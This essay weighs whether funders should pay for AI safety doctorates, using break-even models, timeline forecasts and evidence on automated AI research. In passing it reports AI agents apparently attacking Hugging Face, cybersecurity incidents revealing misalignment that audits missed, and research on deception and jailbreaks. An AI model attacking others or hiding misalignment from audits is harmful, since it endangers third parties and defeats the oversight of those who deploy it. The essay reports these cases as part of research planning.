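In March 2023 Alex Lawsen, a careers adviser at the non-profit 80,000 Hours, calculated that a six-year delay would more than halve the value of someone's career in AI safety. He took his forecast of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive from Metaculus, a website where people predict future events. AGI has no agreed definition, but the term usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can.

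The forecasters gave a 9% chance that AGI, as the question defined it, had already arrived, and a 41% chance that it would arrive after January 2029. If it had not already arrived, the chance that it would arrive after that date was therefore 41/91, or 45%. If work has no value once AGI arrives, someone who starts six years late keeps 45% of the value of starting now. Six years of training would then be worth it if they made the person slightly more than twice as effective.

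In *Whether you should do a PhD doesn’t depend much on timelines*, Lawsen argued against relying on the exact figures because such forecasts are unreliable, and suggested spreading the probability over more years than the forecasters did. He also pointed out that students do research while they train, so a PhD is not a six-year gap in their research. He thought that how well a PhD suits the person could easily matter more than the median forecast.

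### Early work in a growing field

Benjamin Todd, also of 80,000 Hours, replied in the comments that the calculation understated the harm of delay because it treated every year of work before AGI as equally valuable. Todd thought the AI safety community was growing by at least 40% a year and would probably still be growing by 10–20% when the danger arrived, so a year spent building the community would be worth 10–20% more if it came one year earlier. He put a year of work in 2023 at three to ten times the value of one a decade later. Growth of 10–20% a year compounds to a factor of 2.6 to 6.2 over ten years, and a tenfold difference would require growth of about 26% a year.

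Todd also argued that some research has to happen in sequence, so 100 people working for one year would achieve much less than ten people working for ten years. He thought the community could have more impact if AI came soon, so someone who gave equal chances to short, medium and long timelines might put 70% of their effort into the short ones and 15% into each of the others.

Lawsen agreed that growth belonged in the calculation, but said he had also left out several effects that favour later work. People working shortly before AGI will know much better what it looks like. Research leads may become more useful as the field grows, if most newcomers are junior and need direction. A PhD also replaces the most junior years of a career, which are probably the least productive, rather than delaying every year of work. Todd accepted that some work becomes more valuable closer to AGI. Neither estimated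 the net effect.

Tristan Cook, who has modelled when funders should spend money on AI safety, objected on different grounds, arguing that as AI timelines get shorter, fewer people should do PhDs and those who do should be better suited to them. Lawsen doubted that anyone should plan how many people take each route. That is reasonable advice for an individual, but a funder of doctorates has to decide how many places to fund, so it has to consider Cook's argument.

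### A simple break-even model

A funder can redo Lawsen's calculation for any forecast with a short formula. The formula is based on an illustrative model, which is mainly useful for showing which assumptions matter. The model assumes that further human alignment research has no value after a transition date. The chance of the transition is the same every year, with a 50% chance that it comes within *M* years.

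After *M* years, half of the probability remains. After 2*M* years a quarter remains, and so on. A delay of *d* years therefore keeps this share of a career's value:

*S* = 2^(−*d*/*M*)

The break-even multiplier is 1/*S*, or 2^(*d*/*M*). For example, if a five-year delay halves the value of the research, training has to double the researcher's productivity to break even.

Let *r* be a student's research output during the doctorate, as a share of what the same person would have produced in a job. The multiplier then becomes:

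[1 − *r*(1 − *S*)] / *S*

The table uses a five-year delay. In the last column, each year of work is worth 15% more than the same work done a year later, to reflect Todd's point about growth.

| Median years to transition (*M*) | Value kept (*S*) | Multiplier if students produce nothing | Multiplier if *r* = 0.5 | Multiplier if *r* = 0.5 and early work is worth more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 32 | 17 | 33 |
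| 2 | 18% | 5.7 | 3.3 | 6.2 |
| 4 | 42% | 2.4 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| 6 | 56% | 1.8 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| 24 | 87% | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.7 |

A multiplier of 1.4 seems achievable for someone who learns to lead research, though nobody has measured what a doctorate adds. A multiplier of 17 seems achievable for a few people at most. Between these extremes, the result depends heavily on the value of early work. At a median of six years, Todd's adjustment raises the multiplier from 1.4 to 2.3, a larger change than the one between medians of four and six years.

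#### Which way the assumptions err

Assuming that work becomes worthless at the transition makes training look worse than it is. If people still do some useful alignment research afterwards, those who trained for longer will do more of it.

The model also assumes that someone who skips the PhD works at full output from the first day and never improves. Beginners need time to learn the basics in any job, so the model overstates what a student gives up early on. But people also improve on the job. If five years at a company would have made someone 30% more productive, the doctorate has to raise their productivity by more than that.

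Careers in the model never end, so it understates the loss from long delays when *M* is large. Limiting careers to 35 years raises the multiplier for a student who produces nothing from 1.2 to 1.3 at a median of 24 years. At a median of four years the correction is negligible, because the transition would almost certainly come before retirement.

The value of *r* is a guess, and it matters most when timelines are short. A student in a strong alignment group may produce as much as a junior employee, while a first-year student taking courses in an American programme may produce nothing. If *r* were 0.2, the multiplier at a median of two years would be 4.7 instead of 3.3.

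A funder waits longer than a student because the five years start when the student enrols, and a British training centre approved in January 2027 would have no students until autumn 2028. If the median time to the transition is two years, there is a 45% chance that it comes before anyone enrols.

### What current forecasts imply

Forecasters predict when AI will reach various levels of capability, but no major forecast gives a date after which human alignment research stops being useful. A funder has to decide which capability level comes closest to that point.

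The shortest prominent forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) forecasts the arrival of an "Automated Coder", defined as AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The median dates were November 2027 for Daniel Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Eli Lifland. An Automated Coder would not by itself end human research, since people could still choose the questions.

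Three months later, the group made a much more dramatic forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). They wrote that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. At that point, a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. This milestone is closer to a transition date, though human alignment researchers might still have a role. The group also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

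The main cause of the change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying how Anthropic uses AI in its own research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the central result that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, but humans still controlled the research.

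Outsiders can't check much of this evidence. Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors, and METR writes that much of the removed material had several plausible interpretations. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to change their main conclusions.

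Others are less convinced. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that forecasts based on benchmarks overestimate what AI can do in real research. The length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than such forecasts implied. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

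Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, now expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. In December 2025 he said it could be five to ten years away. He admits he sometimes uses urgent language to make governments and the public take AI more seriously, so his dates are not purely forecasts.

In July 2026, before METR's assessment appeared, Metaculus gave a later median of October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The philosopher Toby Ord gives a median of 2038 for AI that could take over the world and would at least double the rate of scientific progress. He kept that date in an August 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, whose summary describes such AI as "the deadline for alignment". Ord's milestone is probably the closest of these to what an alignment funder needs.

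The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its expert panel in April and May 2026. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) reports that the panel's definition of AGI was AI that outperforms a top-10% professional in 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. The panel's median forecast was an 80% chance that AGI arrives before 2100 and, if it does, an arrival date of 2050. Together these imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, which the constant-chance model matches with a median of roughly 33 years.

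The table measures *M* from the end of 2026 and uses a five-year doctorate with *r* = 0.5.

| Forecaster | Forecast made | Milestone | Central date | *M* | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | up to 1 | 17 or more |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | AGI | 2028 or 2029 | about 2 | 3.3 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 | about 6 | 1.4 |
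| Ord | August 2026 | Transformative AI | 2038 | about 12 | 1.2 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | AGI before 2100 | 2050 | about 24 | 1.1 |

A funder who believes any of the last three forecasts can justify paying for doctorates without expecting remarkable gains from the training. If it believes the first, it should fund few new doctorates, if any, unless it expects AI progress to slow or thinks human research will remain useful after the forecast AI arrives.

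Recent forecasting records give reason to doubt the most distant dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked predictions against the previous 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters, people with the best records in predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. Experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Eighteen months is a short test for a forecast about 2050, but a funder should probably expect the panel's median to move earlier.

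Forecasts of short timelines have moved in both directions. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by August it was in 2027. A doctoral student who started in autumn 2025 would have seen all these changes before the end of their first year.

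### Why the median is not enough

Funders with the same median timeline can need very different multipliers. The table compares three funders who all have a median of six years and are considering a five-year doctorate during which the student produces nothing.

| Belief about the transition | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| It will certainly come in exactly six years | 6 |
| The chance is the same every year | 1.8 |
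| 45% chance in three years, 10% in six, 45% in thirty | 1.4 |

The first funder expects one year of work from a graduate and six from someone who starts now. The third expects the graduate to have no time to work in nearly half of cases, and 25 years instead of 30 in another 45%. On average, that funder can expect 11.35 years of work with the doctorate and 15.45 without it.

Most real forecasts are closer to the third kind than the first. In August, Lifland gave an Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 10% chance of arriving after October 2070. A constant yearly chance with the same median would move the later date to about 2037. For someone who shared Lifland's view at the time, the simple formula therefore overstated the multiplier, because it left out many years in which a graduate might still be working.

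In *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, March 2026), Ord argues that everyone should spread their probability widely over when transformative AI will arrive, because well-informed experts disagree by decades and most are themselves uncertain by decades. His own 80% interval runs from three years to a hundred. He gives about a one in five chance of transformative AI within five years, so a project that takes five years to produce results keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. He lists a PhD and training students in AI safety among the kinds of work that are slow to produce results.

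Ord also looked at Kokotajlo's forecast for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo gave a 28% chance that such AI would arrive during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that, and 24% later. So even a leading supporter of short timelines then saw a 37% chance that it would arrive after January 2033. By November, forecasters at the AI Futures Project were giving a 35–65% chance of the same level of AI before 2028, which leaves much less probability for the years after January 2033.

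A weakness of averaging over a wide distribution is that one long timeline can largely determine the result. In the third funder's case, the thirty-year outcome contributes 13.5 of the 15.45 expected years of work. If a year of work is worth ten times as much when AI is three years away, because few people are working on the problem and there is little time left, the multiplier rises from 1.4 to 2.4. The disagreement between Lawsen and Todd is largely about this weighting. In a discussion of *Broad Timelines* on the forum LessWrong, one reader accepted most of Ord's argument for a wide distribution but still thought most people should focus on short timelines.

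### What a slowdown would change

The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. If companies or governments did slow it, doctoral training would become more valuable, because students would have more time to finish and use what they had learned, and because the slowdown would achieve little without enough people to do alignment research during it.

Suppose the transition has a median of two years, but governments agree on a pause that makes it impossible for a fixed time. After the pause, the two-year median applies again. For a five-year doctorate with *r* = 0.5, the multiplier changes as follows:

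| Length of pause | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| No pause | 3.3 |
| 1 year | 3.2 |
| 5 years | 1.9 |
| 10 years | 1.3 |

A one-year pause in AI development would add little to the value of funding doctorates, because most of the students would still be training when it ended. It would help experienced researchers much more, since they could use the extra time immediately. A long pause would make doctorates an attractive investment even to people with very short timelines.

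However, a funder can't wait for governments to agree on a slowdown before it starts paying for training. If governments announced a five-year pause in 2028 and a funder then opened a call for new training centres, the first students would graduate after the pause had ended, while students already midway through a doctorate would be ready in time. Some spending on training is therefore preparation for a slowdown that may not happen.

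The chance of a long slowdown is hard to estimate. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a voluntary global slowdown. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and US President Donald Trump disagreed with Amodei. A voluntary slowdown could end as soon as one company left it. A funder could give a long pause a probability of, say, 10% or 20%, which would put more weight on later dates in its AI timelines.

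### Ord on the timing of different kinds of work

Whether early or late work is better depends partly on the kind of work. *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014) sets out the main effects for existential risks of every kind, including those from AI.

One reason to wait is that people are nearsighted about the future, and may spend years on the wrong problem or on a question that later tools make easy. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. The field's move from agents in simulated worlds to language models is a good example of what he had in mind.

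Four effects favour acting early:

- *Course setting* means finding out whether the current direction is wrong. A correction does more good the sooner it comes.
- *Self-improvement* creates a lasting ability. Ord's example is a university degree, which leaves more years to use the skills if someone takes it early in a career.
- *Growth* brings in more people or money later. Ord thought an early hour spent building a movement could produce a hundred later hours of work.
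- *Serial depth* matters when one stage of research has to finish before the next can begin. Ord was least sure about this effect, since the business examples he knew involved delays of a couple of years at most.

Doctoral funding builds the student's skills, and it adds more researchers if the student later trains others. It also depends less than a narrow research grant on predicting which problems will matter, because a graduate can move to a new problem. A doctorate devoted entirely to one technique loses some of that advantage.

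In 2014 Ord expected most of the danger from AI to lie 25 to 35 years ahead, based on a survey whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040. He therefore recommended a decade of general preparation, then a gradual move to specialist work. By the same reasoning, someone whose median is now two years away should already be doing specialist work. Someone who shares Ord's own median of 2038 still has several years to benefit from training, but no longer has time to train people first and leave nearly all of the research until later.

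### How fast to spend

A funder also has to decide how much of its money to spend now. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models this choice mathematically. In the model, a single funder controls all the money for AI safety and wants to maximise the chance that AGI goes well. Each year the funder can spend on research, spend on influence over AI developers, or save and earn interest.

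Spending builds up a stock of research, which includes both knowledge and skilled researchers, and a stock of influence. Each further pound buys less than the one before. The chance of success depends on both stocks and follows an S-shaped curve: a little preparation achieves almost nothing, more preparation raises the chance quickly, and further gains then become small. The funder chooses its spending to maximise:

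*U* = ∫ *Q*(*t*) × *p*(*t*) × e^(−*δt*) d*t*

Here *p*(*t*) is the probability of AGI arriving at time *t*, *Q*(*t*) is the chance of success if it does, and *δ* is a yearly discount for other catastrophes that could make the work useless. The formula adds up the chance of success over the funder's whole distribution of arrival dates.

Cook and Corlouer found that the best rate of spending was usually between 5% and 35% of a funder's capital each year, and estimated that funders were spending at most 3%. If the median forecast for AGI was 2030 and alignment was hard, the best rate for the rest of the decade was about 35%. It was about 12% with a 2040 median and medium difficulty, and about 5% or 6% with a 2050 median and a hard problem. Compared with spending 4% a year, the best schedule produced results 39% better with a 2030 median and medium difficulty, but under 2% better with a 2050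 median and a hard problem.

These results support spending quickly, but they don't directly support funding doctorates. In the model, money spent on research increases the stock at once, whereas a new doctoral award takes years to produce an experienced researcher. A funder could agree that it should spend 30% of its money this year and still give almost all of that 30% to established groups.

A second version of the model is more relevant to training. The funder has a stock of things that grow, including people, skills and trust, and can use them up on direct work that helps only briefly. Cook and Corlouer call periods of heavy direct work "crunch time". With median AI timelines of 2040 or 2050, the funder should at first use no more than about 3% of the stock each year and let the rest grow. With a 2030 median, it should use 5–10%. Students and supervisors are part of this stock, so longer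 timelines favour training them.

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* put the heaviest direct work after the single most likely year for AGI. One commenter found this strange enough to wonder whether it counted against the model. Cook and Corlouer attributed it to the stock growing faster than the chance of AGI was falling. They also noted that their timelines gave almost no probability to AGI in the first few years, and that a higher early chance would have increased early spending. The same commenter thought the 2% yearly discount was much too high if it covered only catastrophes unrelated to AI.

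The exact percentages deserve little trust. The model has about 40 inputs, and Cook wrote that he had spent at least five minutes thinking about each, "sometimes no more". It leaves out research funded by others, which its creators considered its biggest weakness. Its shortest timeline was eight years from the time of writing, so it does not cover the case of a funder who now expects the transition within two or three years.

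Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, later used the model to estimate how much a funder would gain by correcting a mistaken forecast. A funder that had been nearly certain of medium timelines improved its results by 40% when it became convinced of short ones and changed its spending. One that moved from short to medium timelines gained 20%. This matters to funders who can't decide between forecasts because, on his inputs, planning for too much time was the worse mistake.

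### The option to leave early

A student does not have to commit to five years at the start. Lawsen noted that leaving a PhD is easier than getting into one, so someone whose timelines suddenly shorten can leave and take a job. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* instead describes the degree as locking people in. Students can legally leave, but they may lose a visa or a home, and they leave without a doctorate.

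Suppose a student thinks the median AI timeline is equally likely to be two years or 24, and will learn which is right after one year. A doctorate takes five years, during which the student produces half as much as in a job, and graduating raises productivity by half. On average across the two cases, the doctorate is worth about 2% more than starting work immediately if the student always finishes, and 11% more if the student leaves after a year when the two-year median turns out to be right. These numbers are invented, but they show how the option to leave early can turn a marginal choice into a fairly good one.

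The example optimistically assumes that the student gets clear information early. Lawsen warned that if someone's timelines shorten because AGI has arrived, it is too late to switch, whereas someone who learns that there is more time can still respond. He thought this was a reason to act as if timelines were short. Forecasts also change too often to be a reliable signal. A student who left whenever a prominent median forecast moved earlier, and hoped to return when it moved later, would be unlikely to finish a doctorate.

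A funder could make it easier for students to leave a doctorate early by letting them take the rest of their stipend to a full-time safety project if a panel agrees that the work is urgent, or by keeping their place open for a year while they try a job. Students in the US can often leave with a master's degree after about two years, which is a natural time to reconsider. The funder should not be equally free to end a student's funding early.

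A training centre is less flexible than an individual award because it has already hired staff and promised courses, so it saves little money when a few students leave.

### Spreading money across short and long investments

Ord thinks it matters that a funder can pay for both jobs and PhDs, while an individual has to choose between them. He recommends that governments and most of society do more to prepare for AI arriving soon. But he thinks the people already working on AI safety may have gone too far in that direction and may be underrating work that takes five or more years to produce results. He guesses that if someone's best option before considering AI timelines takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be their best option about half the time after they consider them.

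Zvi reaches a similar conclusion with much shorter timelines. He thinks a plan is bad if it depends on having time beyond 2027, or if it has no fallback in case the crucial events take longer.

The case for spreading money across activities is strongest when each has diminishing returns. Cook and Corlouer guessed that doubling research spending in a year would increase progress by only 23%. Suppose a funder divides its money between quick work and training, and returns to both diminish at this rate. If training is worth half as much as quick work at the same level of spending, the best share for training is about 27%. The share falls to 17% if training is worth a third as much, and to about 4% if it is worth a tenth.

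These shares depend heavily on how quickly returns fall. Cook and Corlouer thought that doubling spending might increase progress by as much as 52%. In that case, if training were worth a third as much as quick work, its best share would be only 6%. A funder can roughly tell which case applies by comparing the quality of the last few projects it funded with that of the first few. If established groups are turning away good work for lack of money, returns have not fallen far and quick grants should get more.

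The type of doctoral award also matters. The table compares the estimated value of three awards decided in January 2027 with that of an untrained researcher who starts work at once. The estimates assume that a completed doctorate raises productivity by half and that students produce half as much as they would in a job.

| Award | *M* = 2 | *M* = 6 | *M* = 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student with two years left | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
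| New student at a British training centre, four years | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| New American fellow, 5.7 years | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.3 |

If the median timeline is long, the three awards are worth almost the same. If it is two years, an award to an existing student is worth more than twice as much as one to a new student, mainly because new students don't start until autumn 2028. The table doesn't include the counterfactual share, which is probably lower for existing students. The best candidates would therefore be students in other subjects who want to switch to alignment but can't on their present funding.

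A funder unsure between short and long timelines could therefore start by spending most of its money on existing students and established groups, and a smaller amount on new doctoral places. If AI progress then slows, or governments agree to slow it, the funder can add more places each year. It can do this much faster if it has kept a few supervisors and training programmes going.

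## Whether human researchers will still be needed when AI does research

A student who starts a PhD in autumn 2027 will graduate around 2032. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the company's target date for an automated AI researcher as March 2028, during that student's first year. If AI systems do take over much of alignment research, the funder may have paid to train someone for work that people no longer do.

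### What AI agents can already do

The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to fix ten common alignment failures in small language models. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards).

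For each failure, five agents built on the model Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed training methods, tested each one by training the small model for about half an hour on one chip, and received scores on three to five benchmarks. It posted the results to a forum where the other agents could build on them. The agents never saw the test questions, and Chen and colleagues kept one benchmark per failure hidden as a further check. They rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

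The agents' top method improved the hidden score for all ten failures, and the methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight human researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score, compared with 20% for the human researchers. Thirty runs in which the agents started from a human idea did about as well as 30 in which they chose their own direction.

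Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers could not test and improve their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, while the human result was the best of about four ideas. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both raised the score and passed the check on general abilities. A researcher who had seen the first results might have fixed this. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine those methods.

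The check on general abilities was also fairly weak. With the best methods, the models scored lower on following instructions for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them, but the test was too small to rule out chance. Anthropic first published the study as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The newer title is more accurate, since the agents could only work on failures that people already knew how to measure.

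OpenAI announced in September that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company plans an automated researcher for 2028 and wants it to work on alignment as well as on more capable models. In a November update titled *Research acceleration*, OpenAI estimated that agents' success rate on tasks that take a person four to eight hours had risen from 13% in March to 35% in October.

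### What they still do badly

Much alignment research has no score to improve, and agents have done worse on such open questions. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS. One question, close to alignment, was about the personas that language models take on and how far people can control them. The other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model learned from. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and graphics chips. One of the researchers who wrote the original paper then reviewed the agent's write-up.

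The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. But the original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had early hypotheses similar to the authors' own but dropped them after experiments too small to settle anything. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but chose its approach after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats and kept the same flawed design. Both agents left more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

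Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written what they were reading. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and saw nearly all the same problems. OpenAI has released stronger models since then, so the results are a poor guide to what agents will be able to do in 2032.

OpenAI's own figures also show that, in the six months before its September report, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026), the company's safety-monitoring researchers credited people with every core idea they named for its two latest models. Researchers on the first stage of training said they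 had developed some ideas for the newer model in conversation with an agent. One researcher had no confidence that people would stay better than agents at coming up with ideas for long.

Anthropic and OpenAI both measured their own systems, and both have commercial reasons to report progress. Anthropic released its code and benchmarks, so other groups can repeat much of the alignment study, but they can't repeat OpenAI's measurements on its internal tasks. OpenAI used an AI system to judge whether each task in its September figures had succeeded, and it warned in November that researchers may now be delegating different kinds of work. Kirgis and colleagues, most of whom work at universities or the UK AI Security Institute, provide much less evidence, though it is more independent.

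Agents may be further ahead in theoretical work. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, gave groups of agents a topic or a whole field and told them to make progress, without supplying any scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had written so much on optimisation theory and physical science that the two researchers expected a full review to take months. They had so far checked less than half of it and found no major scientific error.

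### If AI replaces junior work

New doctoral students often begin with small parts of a larger project, such as writing code or repeating an earlier experiment. AI agents are already good at much of this work. If agents took it over, students would be less useful to their supervisors and would lose the tasks they learn from. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) describes how students learn to code by debugging and to write by writing, and warns that AI can speed up both tasks while cutting out the learning.

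Supervisors may then have less reason to teach. *AI and the research assistant* (2026) cites a model by the economists Garicano and Rayo in which training at work continues only if the junior's work is worth at least as much as the time the senior spends teaching. Suppose a professor spends four hours a week supervising a student whose work saves the professor six, a net gain of two hours. If an AI agent can do the same work after one hour of instructions, the student saves the professor only that hour but still takes four to supervise.

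Paying the student's stipend does not solve this problem, because the professor lacks time. A funder would have to pay for supervision as well, perhaps by buying supervisors out of other teaching.

It is hard to say how much AI agent work the £108,000 for a British studentship would buy. The agents in Anthropic's study each used about $4 of model time an hour. At $1.35 to the pound, the studentship would keep one running day and night for about four years, not counting the cost of chips. But the median OpenAI researcher's agent use came to $2,400 a day at list prices in October, partly because they ran several agents at once. At that rate, the money would last about two months.

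A short period in which AI matches junior researchers but not experts would do little harm to the supply of people, but a long one would leave the field without successors to its research leads. A field of 1,000 researchers that loses 5% a year and trains nobody will still have about 900 after two years, but only about 600 after ten. Research groups could cause this shortage even if each spends its own budget sensibly, so Gusev and Bernal Neira want funders to pay for junior training as shared infrastructure.

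A funder who expects AI to replace junior work should pay for fewer new PhDs, and only where a supervisor is willing to teach students who may be slower than an AI agent. Postdocs are safer if they can already plan and judge experiments, but AI could replace a postdoc who mainly runs other people's code as easily as a student. Established researchers would gain most from money for computing and agents, because they can direct the work immediately.

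### If expert judgement becomes more valuable

AI could also make good researchers scarcer. Suppose agents produce 100,000 alignment results a year and the field has 200 people who can each check one a week. Those people could check about 10,000 a year. Training 20 more people would add about 1,000 checked results, while doubling the number of agents would add none. Someone also has to choose which questions the agents should work on.

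Alignment may depend on judgement more than most subjects do. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that AI agents could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment even if none of them tries to deceive anyone. Researchers can't safely release a powerful model to see whether it does something terrible, so they study substitutes, such as tests of honesty or weaker models. It takes judgement to decide what these substitutes imply about the real system, and to combine many results that may all rest on the same mistaken assumption. In most sciences later experiments correct such errors, but here a company might deploy a dangerous model first.

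This argument supports human expertise less than it may appear to. Bowkis and colleagues worry about tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, so adding more people with the same flaws would not help much. They also expect some future arguments to be too difficult for people to follow. They propose research on training agents to do these tasks reliably, including scalable oversight. A funder could pay for doctorates on that problem, and these would be useful even if graduates could never check most of the agents' output themselves.

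Agents may also learn to judge research. Gusev and Bernal Neira see no reason to expect them to remain worse than people at recognising new or important results. In tests by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers spotted many of the flaws that human experts later named, but they listed serious flaws alongside trivial ones, and the agents treated them all alike. Both papers they reviewed were bad, so the tests don't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

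OpenAI has so far put more human effort into safety as its agents have improved. The working time it recorded for safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, through new hires and transfers from other teams. Growth sped up after July, when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, so part of the increase was a response to that incident.

If judgement becomes the scarce input, established researchers should immediately get money for administrative help and for time to check results. Much of any further funding would only raise their pay. Postdoctoral posts could add capable people within a year or two, especially statisticians and mathematicians. New PhDs would take until the 2030s to help, but the previous section's break-even multiplier would be easier to reach, because training someone an AI agent could replace to direct and check many agents would probably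 do much more than double that person's productivity.

### What a doctorate should teach

The agents' failures on open questions suggest that students most need to practise judging when an experiment is too small to rule out an idea, when to abandon an approach, and which of a reviewer's twenty complaints is fatal. Kirgis and colleagues released the agent's paper on personas along with the expert's review. A supervisor could ask students to review the paper and then compare their criticisms with the expert's.

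AI agents could let doctoral students spend less time on routine programming. *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* (2026) argues that software work now takes up much of a particle physicist's doctorate, and that agents could free students to develop physical intuition, ask good questions and judge whether to trust a result. Machine learning students need to know more about code than physicists do, because software is often what they study. But few of them need to write every data-processing script themselves.

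Doctoral students still need to do some research by hand. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) proposes that students first build methods from scratch, debug their own code and write drafts without AI, and start to use agents only after they have shown basic competence. *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming* (2026) gives the example of a social science student who has worked through a statistical method by hand and can see when AI-written code misuses its assumptions, which a student who only knows how to run the software can't do. Similarly, an alignment student who has built an interpretability tool should be better at noticing when an agent's version measures the wrong thing.

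There is little evidence on how well any of this works. In an experiment described in *Normative boundaries of AI in scientific work* (2026), students with a general chatbot did better in practice sessions but worse once they had to work without it. An AI tutor designed to protect learning largely removed the harm, but Gusev and Bernal Neira add that its users later did no better than students who had used no AI. Practice exercises are also much simpler than research. Gusev and Bernal Neira know of no tested way to give someone an experienced researcher's understanding without the years of smaller tasks.

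Supervisors will have to learn too, and some of their students will know more about AI agents than they do. *Learning by Collaborating in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends mentoring in both directions for this reason. Examiners will need to put less weight on the number of papers a student has written and more on whether the student can explain and defend the work in person.

A funder can support these changes by giving students a budget for AI agents and asking supervisors which skills they will teach without agents. It should not commit to the details for long, because a course designed around the agents of 2026 would be out of date before its first students graduated.

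### Work that would still need people

Independent checking is probably the strongest case for human researchers, because it does not require people to be better than AI at everything. Agents that share training data and methods can make the same errors, and a person may notice something that all of them miss. Companies also need outsiders because their own tests can fail. In a review of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment as severe as the incidents showed.

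Few people do this work inside companies today. Anthropic has given six METR researchers the same access as its employees. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs welcomes the step but says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". If ten companies each had 30 outside researchers, there would be 300 such jobs. A doctorate is good preparation for deciding whether an experiment supports a company's claim, but it is much less necessary for running standard tests or looking for security holes, which engineers can do with help from AI agents.

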